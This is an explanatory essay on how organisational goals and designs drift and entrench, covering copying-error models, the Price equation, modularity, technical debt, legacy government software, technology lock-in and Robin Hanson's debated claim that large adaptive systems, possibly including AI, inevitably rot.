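New staff can quickly change an organisation's goals. In *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt, a former executive, recalls taking over a firm with a bad culture and about 110 employees, of whom only 10 were left a year later. Hanson suggests that this works because people who already share a culture are reluctant to change it, whereas newcomers readily accept a new one. Rutt intended the change, and his account is the only evidence that it succeeded. But if newcomers readily accept what they are taught, ordinary turnover can also change a goal by accident, when they learn it slightly wrong.

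Suppose each group of staff passes the goal on with a typical error of size *s*, equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so after *n* handovers the total variance is *ns*² and the typical total error is *s*√*n*. If the typical error is 3 percent per handover, it grows to 3% × √100, or 30 percent, after 100 handovers. Some organisations would end up well above the original value and others well below it, but the average across organisations would not change.

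The figure of 3 percent comes from research on perception, which found that people usually cannot see a difference in length between two lines if it is smaller than this. Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi (2012), in *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation*, tested whether such errors build up as the formula predicts. They arranged 200 people in 20 chains of ten. Each person saw the previous person's picture of a stone handaxe on a tablet and resized a second picture to match it. The typical error was 3.4 percent, and the handaxe sizes in different chains diverged about as much as predicted.

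The average did not always stay put, however. When the second picture started out too large, people tended to leave it too large, and the handaxes grew from one person to the next. Other experiments have found systematic errors too. The magazine Sapiens describes one in which people passing on rhythms altered them to fit their physical surroundings, until each setting had a stable rhythm of its own. Even a small bias eventually matters more than a larger random error, because it never cancels out. On the other hand, a little correction towards a fixed standard at each handover is enough to stop random errors from accumulating:

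| Handovers | Random error of 3% each time | Random error of 3%, with a tenth of the accumulated error corrected each time | Upward bias of 1% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 6% | 10% |
| 100 | 30% | 7% | 170% |

Kempe and colleagues compared their model with measurements of 2,601 handaxes made over more than a million years. Copying error alone would have taken less than 4,000 years to produce more variation in length than these handaxes show, so something seems to have corrected their sizes. One possible reason is that a handaxe has to fit the hand, so makers could tell when the size was wrong without knowing what their ancestors had intended.

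The 30 percent is only an illustration, because an organisation's goal is not a length and nobody has measured its error per handover. Turnover need not cause much drift if the goal is written down and people consult it. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (2015) examined fifteen years of the encyclopedia's norms and found that the network had kept its early features and that some had even grown stronger.

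### How selection differs from random error

Random errors spread goals out, while selection moves their average in a particular direction. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates selection from changes that occur in copying:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is some measurable feature of an organisation, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The left side is the change in average *z* from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is the effect of selection, which is positive if organisations with higher *z* leave more successors. The second is the average difference in *z* between organisations and their successors, weighted by the number of successors each organisation leaves.

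Suppose half the charities in a group spend 10 percent of their income on fundraising and half spend 30 percent, for an average of 20 percent. The low spenders leave an average of 0.8 successors each and the high spenders 1.2. If every successor copies its parent exactly, the first term is 2 percentage points and the second is zero. The average rises to 22 percent although no charity has changed its policy. Random copying errors would widen the spread but leave this average unchanged. If successors also tended to spend one point more than their parents, the second term would add that point, raising the average to 23 percent.

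If the high spenders keep their advantage of three successors to two, the average reaches 29.7 percent after ten generations and then almost stops rising, because few low spenders are left to replace. Selection therefore requires variety as well as differences in success. It also favours whatever helps an organisation survive and spread, which in this example is fundraising, whether or not that helps the people the charity was set up to serve.

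### Hanson's claim about global culture

Hanson argues that the world's cultures now have too little variety and face too little selection. A few centuries ago, he says, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them close to starvation. Those that adopted harmful customs lost out to their neighbours through famine, disease or invasion. Today there are only a few large cultures, which are rich and seldom fight wars of survival, so a harmful change in values can last a long time. Values concerning work, family and religion are also changing faster than ever.

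He uses "drift" for any change that comes neither from selection nor from a response that past selection built in, such as the way animals change with the seasons. This covers steady trends as well as random errors. He thinks the selection term in the Price equation has shrunk while the copying term has grown. He sees a small-scale version in companies, where cultures usually get worse even though managers can dismiss almost anyone and would gain a great deal by preventing it. Industry improves anyway because better companies replace worse ones, but a global culture has few rivals that could replace it.

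The main objection is that people may change their values for good reasons. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases two conversations about AI in which Hanson's guests defended versions of this view. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most modern values, including the rejection of slavery. The AI researcher Katja Grace doubted that people's deepest values had changed much, as opposed to their ideas about how to achieve them. Hanson replied that ancient people would object to a good deal, such as our neglect of their gods and lack of respect for elders. He also thought that argument has little influence on values, and that people mostly go along with the world around them.

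The two sides partly judge by different standards. Hanson asks whether a change helps a culture survive, while Mowshowitz asks whether people would approve of it. For example, a society might decide after careful thought to have fewer children, and shrink as a result. The objection is stronger against Hanson's inference that unselected changes are probably harmful, because people can notice a bad result and correct it before it destroys their society. Hanson admits that he has little confidence in judging whether any single change is good or bad. His case depends on many untested changes accumulating, and he does not measure the total harm.

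### Aims that lasted for centuries

Copying errors accumulate because each generation copies the previous one. If each of 100 generations instead copied the original with an error of 3 percent, the last would still differ from the original by only about 3 percent. Religious orders do something like this when they require members to live by a founder's written rule. The Carthusians, an order of Catholic hermits founded in 1084, still live in silence and solitude. They test newcomers for years before accepting them for life, and they send visitors to inspect each monastery. One drawback is that few people want such a life, so the order has only a few hundred members.

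A written rule still needs interpretation. Francis of Assisi told his friars to own nothing, and in his Testament of 1226 he forbade them to add explanations to his rule. In 1230, after the friars asked for guidance, Pope Gregory IX decided that the Testament did not bind them and that they could use property that belonged to others. The Franciscans became one of the largest orders in the Church, but they argued about poverty for centuries and formally split in 1517.

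Courts preserve their principles by following precedent, their earlier written decisions. In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that it had to follow its own past decisions, which meant that only Parliament could correct its mistakes. The judges gave up the rule in 1966, saying that following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice. The court had kept its decisions stable but sacrificed some of the justice they were supposed to serve, which comes close to Merton's goal displacement.

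An organisation can also protect its aims by giving its leaders less to defend. *Maintaining Goals in a Mutual-Benefit Association* (Hudson, 1978) describes an association whose lay board kept its professional employees subordinate in key decisions and often paid supervisors less than the professional staff. The association also tried to hand every programme over to another organisation. It succeeded often enough that no group of staff could build a power base around a programme, but this meant repeatedly giving up programmes that had succeeded.

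### Telling drift from learning

An organisation that never changed its goals could not learn that they were mistaken. Learning and drift can produce the same change for different reasons. An organisation learns when it changes course because of evidence about how to serve purposes that its founders or members would still accept. It has drifted if it would have made the change regardless of the evidence.

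Suppose a charity that teaches adults to read switches to teaching young children. Its directors may have found that early lessons do more good, or that photographs of children bring in more money. The classes look the same either way, and the directors will probably give the first reason in public. An outsider could identify the real reason only by knowing what the directors would have done if the evidence had shown that teaching adults does more good.

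Insiders hold most of the records that could settle this. O'Connor spoke of medical research and patient care when he presented the foundation's new programme to the press, while Glasser's remark about "fantasy hope" was in a private letter. Even insiders can misjudge their own reasons. Hanson points out that the winners of a dispute over values tend to describe the outcome as progress, and people who join later learn their standards from the winners. It helps if leaders write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. The polio foundation set out its criteria before it chose a new cause, but these included how well the cause would suit its fundraising.

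## How early design choices become too costly to change

Even when the members of an organisation agree that its goals have drifted, they may be unable to go back, because staff, rules and equipment have adapted to the new goals. Machines, software and living things become hard to change for the same reason. An engineer can replace a part on its own if nothing else relies on it, but if a hundred other parts do, the engineer also has to check them and alter any that no longer fit. Early parts are usually the hardest to change, because other parts have had the longest time to become dependent on them.

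### Counting what depends on a part

The philosopher William Wimsatt calls this effect generative entrenchment. In *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, Wimsatt and Schank (2004) draw a network with arrows from each part to the parts it affects, and define a part's entrenchment as how much of the network can be reached from it by following the arrows. In the simplest models, the chance that changing a part will be an improvement falls exponentially with the number of parts downstream. Suppose each dependent part has a 95 percent chance of still working after the change. The chance that they all still work is 60 percent if there are 10 of them and 0.6 percent if there are 100.

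The notochord, a flexible rod that forms along the back of every vertebrate embryo, is an example from biology. It supported the bodies of vertebrates' distant ancestors. In humans the spine now supports the body, and all that remains of the rod in adults is the soft centre of the discs between the vertebrae. But the embryo still forms the rod, because chemical signals from it shape the developing spinal cord and vertebrae. A mutation that removed the rod would disrupt both.

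If entrenchment works this way, species should differ less in the early stages of development than in later ones. They often do, but the very earliest stages vary more than the middle ones, and early changes are fairly common in amphibians. Wimsatt and Schank accept these exceptions and suggest that simple models may miss them because they leave out duplicate parts and other backups, which make an organism less dependent on any single part.

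The biologist Stuart Kauffman simulated the evolution of populations of 100 gene networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections, and made every connection equally important to survival. After 1,000 generations, mutation had replaced about 45 percent of the good connections. He concluded that natural selection could not preserve the particular design of a large network. Wimsatt and Schank ran a similar simulation but made the loss of a connection more harmful if more genes lay downstream of it. Their networks lost about half of their good connections, but almost all the losses were among the less entrenched ones, which had fewer genes downstream.

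Wimsatt extended the idea to technology in *Engineering Design Principles in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a simple example. Engineers have to choose it before they lay any track, and every axle and set of points then has to fit it. *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is also more valuable to a railway if more of the connecting railways use it.

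People can still change an entrenched design if they act together. In 1886 the railways of the American South, which had a gauge of five feet, moved one rail three inches inwards on about 11,500 miles of track in two days. They had spent months preparing and had already altered many wheels and axles. They also had a strong reason to switch, since the new gauge was within half an inch of the one most of the country already used.

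### The two watchmakers

Large systems need not be this rigid. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the advantage of modularity with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, so he loses all his work on that watch when he takes a call. Hora makes stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only his work on the assembly he puts down.

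Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each attempt has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, chance of success. Simon also took into account the work lost per interruption, about 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora, and estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora.

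The exact ratio is about half that. If *p* is the chance of a call, a watchmaker needs an average of

[1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ − 1]/*p*

additions to complete an assembly of *n* parts. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million additions for a watch. Hora needs 10.6 for each assembly, or 1,174 for a watch. Simon's shortcut counted each of Hora's attempts as five parts of work, although nine out of ten attempts run to the full ten. At one addition per second, Hora would finish a watch in 20 minutes and Tempus in 27 days.

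| Chance of a call per part added | Additions per watch, Tempus | Additions per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 |

Modularity adds work, because Hora has to join his sub-assemblies together as well as build them. If calls are rare enough, Tempus is faster. Simon used the story to argue that complex organisms can evolve much more quickly if there are stable intermediate forms, though he warned against taking the numbers seriously.

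Hora's watches are also easier to alter. To replace one part, he has to rebuild the small assembly that contains it, the larger unit around that, and the final assembly, a total of 30 additions. Tempus would have to reassemble all 1,000 parts.

### How modules grow together

Modules stay separate only if people resist taking shortcuts between them. Suppose Hora wants to add a date display. He could build a new sub-assembly for it, but driving the display from a wheel in an existing one would be quicker. If he uses that wheel, anyone who later changes that sub-assembly also has to account for the date display.

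One link between parts adds little work to a change, but the work can rise sharply as links accumulate. Suppose each part that changes forces changes in *k* others on average. If *k* is less than 1 and the chains don't overlap, a single change leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) changes in total. That total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. If *k* reaches 1, the changes may spread through most of the system.

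Programmers call the extra work that builds up from shortcuts technical debt, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A shortcut is like a loan, and the extra work it causes later is the interest. If a shortcut saves ten days now but adds half a day to every later change, it saves time overall as long as fewer than 20 changes follow. After that it loses time, unless the programmers have repaid the loan by tidying up the code. Debt can be sensible for a program that its owners will soon retire, but programs often last much longer than expected.

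Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied an IBM operating system in the 1970s, proposed laws to describe how programs age, eventually eight in all. They apply to programs that do a job in the outside world, such as calculating tax, rather than solve a fixed mathematical problem. The first law is that people must keep adapting such a program or it will become less and less satisfactory. The second is that a program becomes more complex as it changes, unless someone works to prevent this. Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady found that the number of modules in the IBM system grew steadily with each release, while the number affected by each release grew exponentially.

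The second law is hard to refute, because if a program stays simple, one can always say that somebody did the necessary work. In practice, the law means that this work has to continue for as long as the program is in use. Some large programs have nevertheless kept growing quickly. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found in 2000 that Linux, a free operating system, had been growing at an increasing rate for six years. Much of the new code was for drivers, which operate particular devices and mostly do not depend on each other, so programmers could add them without changing the core. Hanson and the computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagree in *Why Does Software Rot?* about whether Linux is an exception to decay.

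Clemente Izurieta and James Bieman looked for decay in the design patterns of three successful programs. Design patterns are standard ways of arranging code to solve common problems. They distinguished rot, in which changes break a pattern's structure, from grime, in which unrelated code builds up around it. They found no rot but a good deal of grime, mostly new dependencies that made the code less modular and harder to test. *Object Oriented Design Pattern Decay* describes the patterns as obscured rather than broken. Three successful programs are a small and favourable sample, since programs that decayed badly may not have survived to be studied.

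Hanson cites this research in *Will World Government Rot?* as evidence that software rots. Izurieta and Bieman found grime but nothing that they would call rot. The grime still supports Hanson's claim, because he uses "rot" more broadly than they do.

### A tax file from 1965

GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) lists the 11 federal computer systems most in need of replacement, out of 69 that agencies put forward. GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons, but National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* identifies "System 9" as the Business Master File, the counterpart to the IRS's master file for individuals. The IRS has used it since 1965 and spends $331.8 million a year to run it, 44 percent of the total for all 11 systems.

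The IRS file's oldest hardware was only a year old, but its software is hard to replace because tax rules are written directly into code in an obsolete language. The IRS began a five-year replacement project in November 2023 and put the cost at $549 million. An independent estimate came to $1.25 billion, though officials thought it assumed too large a project. Even the higher figure is less than four years of upkeep, so replacement would be well worth the money if it eliminated most of that expense. But the IRS has not estimated the savings. It expects the replacement for another old system, which tracks cases and sends notices to taxpayers, to cost more to run than the original.

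The upkeep figure may depend on which costs officials include. The Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* shows only $98 million spent on operating and maintaining tax account systems in 2025. It lists mainframes and other computing separately, at $400 million, and GAO's figure may include part of that amount.

The financial case for replacement can be weak even when a system is very old. The Defense Department has used the same system to manage contracts since 1964. In 2000 it announced that it would retire the system in 2002, but replacing it proved too difficult, and it was still in use in 2025. According to GAO, modernizing the system would cost $60 million to $90 million and save $870,000 to $2.6 million a year. At best, the project would take 23 years to pay for itself. Such a project is easy to put off every year, but the average age of the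 system's developers and technical experts is already above 60.

People who want to replace an old system may not know what depends on it. TIGTA could not determine which other projects a delay to the new engine for individual tax accounts would affect, because the IRS's plan did not name them. Tests of the new engine also revealed inconsistencies in the old file's data. These had caused no trouble in daily use, but they prevented the new programs' output from matching the old. Engineers have since used AI tools to improve some of the other code they converted.

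Meanwhile, Congress keeps changing the tax law, so the IRS has to keep changing its programs, as Lehman's first law implies. That requires people who know how to change them. FedScoop reports that the system for processing individual paper returns was unavailable for the first six weeks of 2026. Officials told GAO that losing experienced staff who bought technology had delayed updates for new tax laws and electronic refunds. GAO found that paper returns took longer to process as a result.

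### How a small early lead becomes permanent

Buyers alone can entrench a technology if each buyer's choice affects the next. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer technology A or technology B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that eventually every new buyer chooses the same technology, whatever they would naturally prefer.

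Suppose buyers value their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 7, and add 1 to each for every person who already uses it. They will go against their own preference only if the other technology is more than three users ahead. In this run, A gets ahead because more of the early buyers happen to prefer it:

| Buyer | Prefers | Existing users of A | Existing users of B | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses |
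|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 | A |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 | 11 | 8 | A |
| 4 | A | 2 | 1 | 12 | 8 | A |
| 5 | B | 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 | B |
| 6 | A | 3 | 2 | 13 | 9 | A |
| 7 | A | 4 | 2 | 14 | 9 | A |
| 8 | A | 5 | 2 | 15 | 9 | A |
| 9 | B | 6 | 2 | 13 | 12 | A |

The ninth buyer prefers B but chooses A, and so does everyone who comes later, because A's lead can now only grow. With these values, one technology gets four users ahead after an average of 16 buyers, and A and B are equally likely to win. If existing users added nothing to a technology's value, the market would stay roughly evenly divided.

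A would have won even if B had been better in the long run. Suppose B would become worth 20 points more to everyone once it had 50 users. The ninth buyer would still choose A, because B has only two users. Arthur concluded that a market can lock in to an inefficient technology and that standard taxes or subsidies may not easily shift the market. In the example, the subsidy needed to win a buyer over to B grows with every sale of A. Buyers who anticipate others' choices can make lock-in more likely, because they have a reason to join the expected winner early.

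Whether one technology drives out the other depends on how long the benefits of extra users keep growing. If existing users could never add more than 2 points to a technology's value, that benefit could not outweigh a preference worth 3 points, and both technologies would survive.

### The keyboard dispute

The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the typewriter market had locked in an inferior keyboard layout, QWERTY. Typists learned QWERTY because most typewriters had it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because most typists knew the layout. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that David believed was faster, but by then switching would have meant retraining typists and replacing their machines.

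*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. David had relied partly on a wartime US Navy study in which typists who switched to Dvorak quickly recovered the cost of retraining. Dvorak himself was the Navy's leading expert on such studies at the time. In a 1956 trial for the US government, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than a group given further training on QWERTY. Ergonomic studies have found that Dvorak has an advantage of about 2 to 6 percent.

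If Dvorak's true advantage is 5 percent, a typist who spends 100 hours retraining has to type for about 2,000 hours to recover the time. Many people would reasonably decide not to bother. Someone learning to type for the first time would not have to retrain, but would still find QWERTY on almost every keyboard. Most computers can now switch layouts in software, but very few people do so, perhaps because Dvorak offers so little or because the habit is so strong. QWERTY is good evidence that an early design can last for more than a century, though not that a market can get stuck with a much worse one.

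### Firms organised around an old design

A firm can miss a better design because it has organised its staff around the old one. In a 1990 study of innovation, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark distinguished knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how they fit together. Once a design has settled, a firm usually gives each part to a separate group, and the groups learn what they need to ask each other. This saves time while the design stays the same. If a later design fits the parts together differently, the groups may keep asking the old questions.

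Henderson and Clark studied makers of aligners, machines that help print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Early aligners pressed a patterned mask against the wafer, which damaged the mask. In 1973 Kasper Instruments, which had about half the market, introduced an aligner that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer. Its engineers treated the gap as an extra feature, although an accurate gap required several other parts to work together in new ways. When customers had trouble with the machine, Kasper blamed their methods. Canon later brought out a machine designed around the gap, which Kasper's engineers examined and dismissed as a copy. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

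The engineers understood all the parts in Canon's machine, so a lack of technical skill does not explain their mistake. Leading firms in the industry also struggled with later changes of this kind, even when they invested heavily in the new equipment. But this is only one small industry, and some of those firms may have lost their lead for other reasons.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that the organisations that survive tend to be hard to change. Customers and investors favour organisations that do the same thing reliably and can account for what they have done, and this requires stable routines and lines of authority, which are hard to alter. Hannan and Freeman called this resistance to change structural inertia and expected it to be strongest in an organisation's core, meaning its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and choice of market. An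 organisation that changes its core has to learn new routines, and for a while it may be as likely to fail as a new one.

In 1993, Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett used the histories of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over almost two centuries to test whether major changes make an organization more likely to fail. Newspapers that made such changes were more likely to close soon afterwards, especially if they were old, but the extra risk faded for those that survived. Managers who put off a reform may therefore be right about the immediate danger, even if the delay makes the reform harder later. But the newspapers did not change at random, and some may have changed because they were already failing.

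## The view that all large adaptive systems decay

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson says that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to the next. He thinks this tendency explains entrenched software, ageing firms and the set ways of old minds. He also sees it in product designs, species and individual cells, and elsewhere he adds legal codes and empires. Because he sees it in both living things and programs, he expects AI systems to rot too.

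Rot in this sense is different from wear. A chair decays because its wood does, and new wood will fix it. In *Rot*, a Minds Almost Meeting podcast conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson points out that a computer can preserve every bit of a program for a century, yet programs still become harder to change usefully. A system can also rot without dying. A government agency with no competitors may get steadily worse at its job and survive, and an army may decay during a long peace without anyone noticing until the next war.

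### Architecture and content

Hanson, who was a software engineer for nine years, thinks software is the case people understand best. When customers want something new or the hardware changes, programmers usually have to make matching changes in several modules, which then depend on one another. Programmers can refactor the code, reorganising it to make it more modular again, but Hanson says this works less well each time.

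Callard asked why programmers don't make each change without creating the new dependence. Hanson called this a deep question and said he had no good answer, though people who write a lot of software see such dependences arise. He suggested that a more general design could handle many new demands at once, but such designs are hard to find, so people seldom look for them. His explanation therefore depends partly on this difficulty, and he does not claim to have shown that rot is unavoidable.

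He also divides every system into content, which people can easily add or change without changing the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. The division is a matter of degree. Suppose a hospital stores each patient's record under a first name and a surname. Adding a patient changes the content, but allowing for patients who have only one name changes the architecture, because every program that reads the records expects two. The hospital can alter all the programs if there are five, but if there are 500, it will probably tell clerks to type the same name twice.

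The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder it is to change. A system can therefore grow quickly and become more useful while losing the ability to do anything fundamentally different.

### The exchange with Lemire

Old programs stop working if nobody maintains them, but Hanson makes the more surprising claim that updates themselves cause decay. Lemire, in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, replied that some of the most heavily updated programs have become more flexible. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of Linux for one kind of personal computer. By 2015, when Lemire was writing, it had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, and Google had built Android on it. The web server Apache takes its name from a pun about how often people had patched it. Lemire also used a Java programming interface that dated from 1998 or earlier and had improved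 with repeated updates.

Lemire credited modularity, along with better tools for testing code and tracking changes. If a phone has no sound, for example, a programmer can usually look for the fault in a few thousand lines of driver code and ignore the millions of others. He saw no reason an AI could not keep learning almost forever, and expected older AIs to be better than younger ones at most things.

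Hanson answered that these systems grew large and old because their core architecture stayed the same. That architecture suited a stable problem well enough that nobody wanted to start a competing system from scratch. He argued that people mostly do start again when a new environment needs a different architecture. Lemire had mentioned that some companies were replacing Oracle's database, whose original designers had not planned for thousands of servers in a cloud. Lemire thought this did not mean that Oracle had got worse, and he attributed much of the urge to rewrite software to programmers who would rather write code than read it. Hanson thought rewriting was far too common for that to explain it.

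His answer is hard to test as it stands, because he can say the problem was stable whenever a program lasts and that it changed whenever people replace one. The problem Linux solves could be described either way. Linux went from desktop computers to phones and data centres, which looks like a large change of environment, but all these machines need an operating system to share out memory and processor time. Part of the claim is also true by definition, since architecture is the part of a system that people cannot easily change on its own.

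Lemire proposed a test. If Hanson is right, heavily modified programs should age faster than programs left alone, and the damage should be measurable. Lemire expected the opposite. But a simple comparison would be biased in his favour because, as he says, the best projects attract the most updates.

In a fairer test, engineers would record which parts of several programs were architecture before anyone knew which programs would last. Years later, other engineers would try to make the same new changes to old and young programs of similar size and quality. If changes to the architecture took no longer in the old, heavily modified programs, that would be evidence against Hanson's view. Neither he nor Lemire reports a measurement like this. Linux's growth through device drivers, which programmers could add without changing the core, fits both accounts, because Lemire would call it modularity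 and Hanson would call it content.

### Old firms do not die faster

If decay makes systems fragile, we might expect older ones to fail at a higher rate. In *Demographics of co-ageing complex systems*, Eskin and Vural (2024) say that nearly all complex systems age this way, although their data come from worms, trees and chess games. Companies seem to be an exception.

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, analysed 26,561 companies whose shares traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. They found that a company's risk of disappearing in any given year was roughly the same whatever its age. With a constant yearly risk λ, the share of companies that survive for *t* years is

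*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*),

and half of them are gone after 0.69/λ years. One estimate put λ at 0.058, which gives a half-life of about 12 years. Two methods that did not assume a constant risk gave half-lives of 10 to 11 years.

A company "died" in this study when it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45 percent of these deaths, and bankruptcy or liquidation caused only 8 percent. A buyer may want a company because it is failing or because it is doing well, so many of these deaths are poor evidence of decay. But the risk was roughly constant both for mergers and for other deaths. The measure of age is also a problem, because Daepp and colleagues counted from a company's first sales report in their database. A company founded in 1900 that joined the stock market in 1980 would count as new in 1980.

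A constant death rate can also hide decay if some companies are sturdier than others. Suppose half of a group have a 10 percent chance of dying each year and half have a 2 percent chance. The group's death rate starts at 6 percent and falls to about 3 percent after 20 years, because most of the fragile companies have died. For the rate to stay at 6 percent, the survivors would have to become more fragile. Real companies do differ in sturdiness, as Daepp and colleagues found that those that were larger at the start tended to last longer. The constant death rate they found is therefore compatible with decay but isn't evidence for it.

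Richmond and Roehner (2022) argue in *On the Mortality of Companies* that companies do age, much like people. In American data covering more than 500,000 start-ups from each year, the death rate fell for the first 20 years or so. They also found that the death rate rises among older companies, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from just 53 companies that were in Britain's FTSE 100 share index in 1984 and missing from it in 2021. Leaving out the companies that survived exaggerates the death rate, usually most at the oldest ages.

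Hanson accepts that firms' death rate does not seem to depend on age. In *Will World Government Rot?* he argues from growth instead, citing *Firm Age, Productivity, and Intangible Capital* (Hosono, Takizawa and Yamanouchi, 2020). The paper uses data from 1994 to 2018 from a government survey of Japanese firms with at least 50 employees. Young firms grew fastest, and average growth fell to about zero 30 to 40 years after founding. Productivity rose until a firm was about 20 years old and then dropped quickly.

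That drop is the best support for Hanson in the firm data, but it may have causes other than decay. Hosono and colleagues had no direct measure of the firms' output, so they inferred productivity from sales, using assumptions about prices and demand. They attribute the rapid drop to firms losing sales while keeping their buildings and machines. A firm might lose sales because its procedures had become too rigid, or because customers wanted less of what its whole industry made. Slower growth alone is even weaker evidence, since a perfectly adaptable firm will also stop growing once it has won most of the customers it can serve.

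Firms also adapted constantly and got better at their work during their first 20 years, and the study links much of their growth to the know-how they built up. Hanson allows for an early period of improvement, but his thesis does not specify how long it should last. If an AI system improved for a thousand years before it began to decay, the thesis would still be true but would have little practical importance.

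### States that age for two centuries

Hanson later added to his list of evidence *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which applied the same kind of survival analysis to premodern states. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes the study's two databases, one with 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800 and the other with 291 political units. In both, the risk that a state would end rose for about two centuries and then levelled off.

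The rise fits Hanson's thesis, but the levelling off is less expected. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the risk of death in humans doubles every six to seven years, so it grows 50- to 100-fold over 40 years of adult life. If states kept decaying, their risk should keep rising too. Perhaps each state's risk does keep rising, but the average levels off because the states that reach 200 years are unusually sturdy. Or old states may find ways to renew themselves. The University of Exeter quotes the researchers as saying that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

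Other analyses have not found the rise. An earlier study of 42 empires found that an empire was as likely to end when young as when old. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, also found a constant risk, using data compiled by Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors. *Cliophysics*, a study of African governments, found that in some countries the risk of regime change was high at first and rose again later, but that it followed different patterns in others.

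The results may depend on what counts as the end of a state. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts Kemp's database, warns that many of the dates are uncertain and that the data do not separate collapses from events such as a change in the ruling elite. In some versions of the data, a state ends when a new dynasty takes over a working administration, though the administration may be as adaptable as before.

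Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states might become vulnerable because of environmental damage, growing inequality, institutions that extract wealth from the population, or increasing complexity. Only increasing complexity is close to what Hanson means by rot. Exhausted soil, for example, could bring down a state even if its laws were still as easy to change as when it was founded.

Recovery from crises is more direct evidence of adaptability. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and Resilience reports that each recovery was slower than the one before. Hanson's thesis implies this pattern, but the evidence covers only four crises in one region. The Finnish newspapers are the closest comparison among firms, since the older ones were especially likely to close after a major change.

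### Why some species keep adapting

Hanson grants one clear exception, which is biological evolution. If every species lost adaptability as it adapted, life would have become steadily worse at coping with change over billions of years and eventually died out, or the only survivors would be descendants of species that had stayed almost unchanged in a few stable places. Neither has happened. Species that specialise in one environment do seem to go extinct more easily, but generalists have stayed adaptable through a great many changes.

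He illustrates the difference with beetles. A generalist beetle that settles in a desert will become very good at living there. If its descendants later end up in a jungle, they will adapt less well than the original beetle would have. Most new species therefore come from the minority that stayed general.

Hanson thinks generalist species are more likely to stay adaptable by continually giving up a lot than through a design that prevents rot with little sacrifice. If evolution had found such a design, which engineers might one day copy, it would also have used it in individual animals, but animals grow old. Species that did not make the sacrifice may have done better for a while, but they eventually died out.

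The fact that animals age is weak evidence that keeping a body young takes a lot of resources. Suppose predators and accidents kill 20 percent of a species each year. Only about 1 percent of its members will reach the age of 20, so a mutation that kept older bodies young would help very few of them. Such a mutation might not spread even if it required almost no extra resources. Hanson himself tells Callard that most animals do not die of old age.

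A species also differs from a body or a program because it consists of many competing organisms, and each generation of animals grows from single cells instead of inheriting its parents' worn bodies. Hanson draws a similar contrast between firms, which he thinks rot, and industries with many competing firms, which keep innovating. On this view, a population can stay adaptable even though its members do not, but it loses the members that fail.

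A single system can avoid rot if its task never changes. Minds Almost Meeting gives the example of software for calculations with matrices (tables of numbers). Mathematicians don't want to redefine matrix multiplication, so the code still works after decades. Hanson also recommends having fewer rules, so that there is less to keep consistent. Neither remedy would help much with an AI that had to run a government or do research, because that work is complicated and its demands keep changing.

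### A mind that improves itself forever

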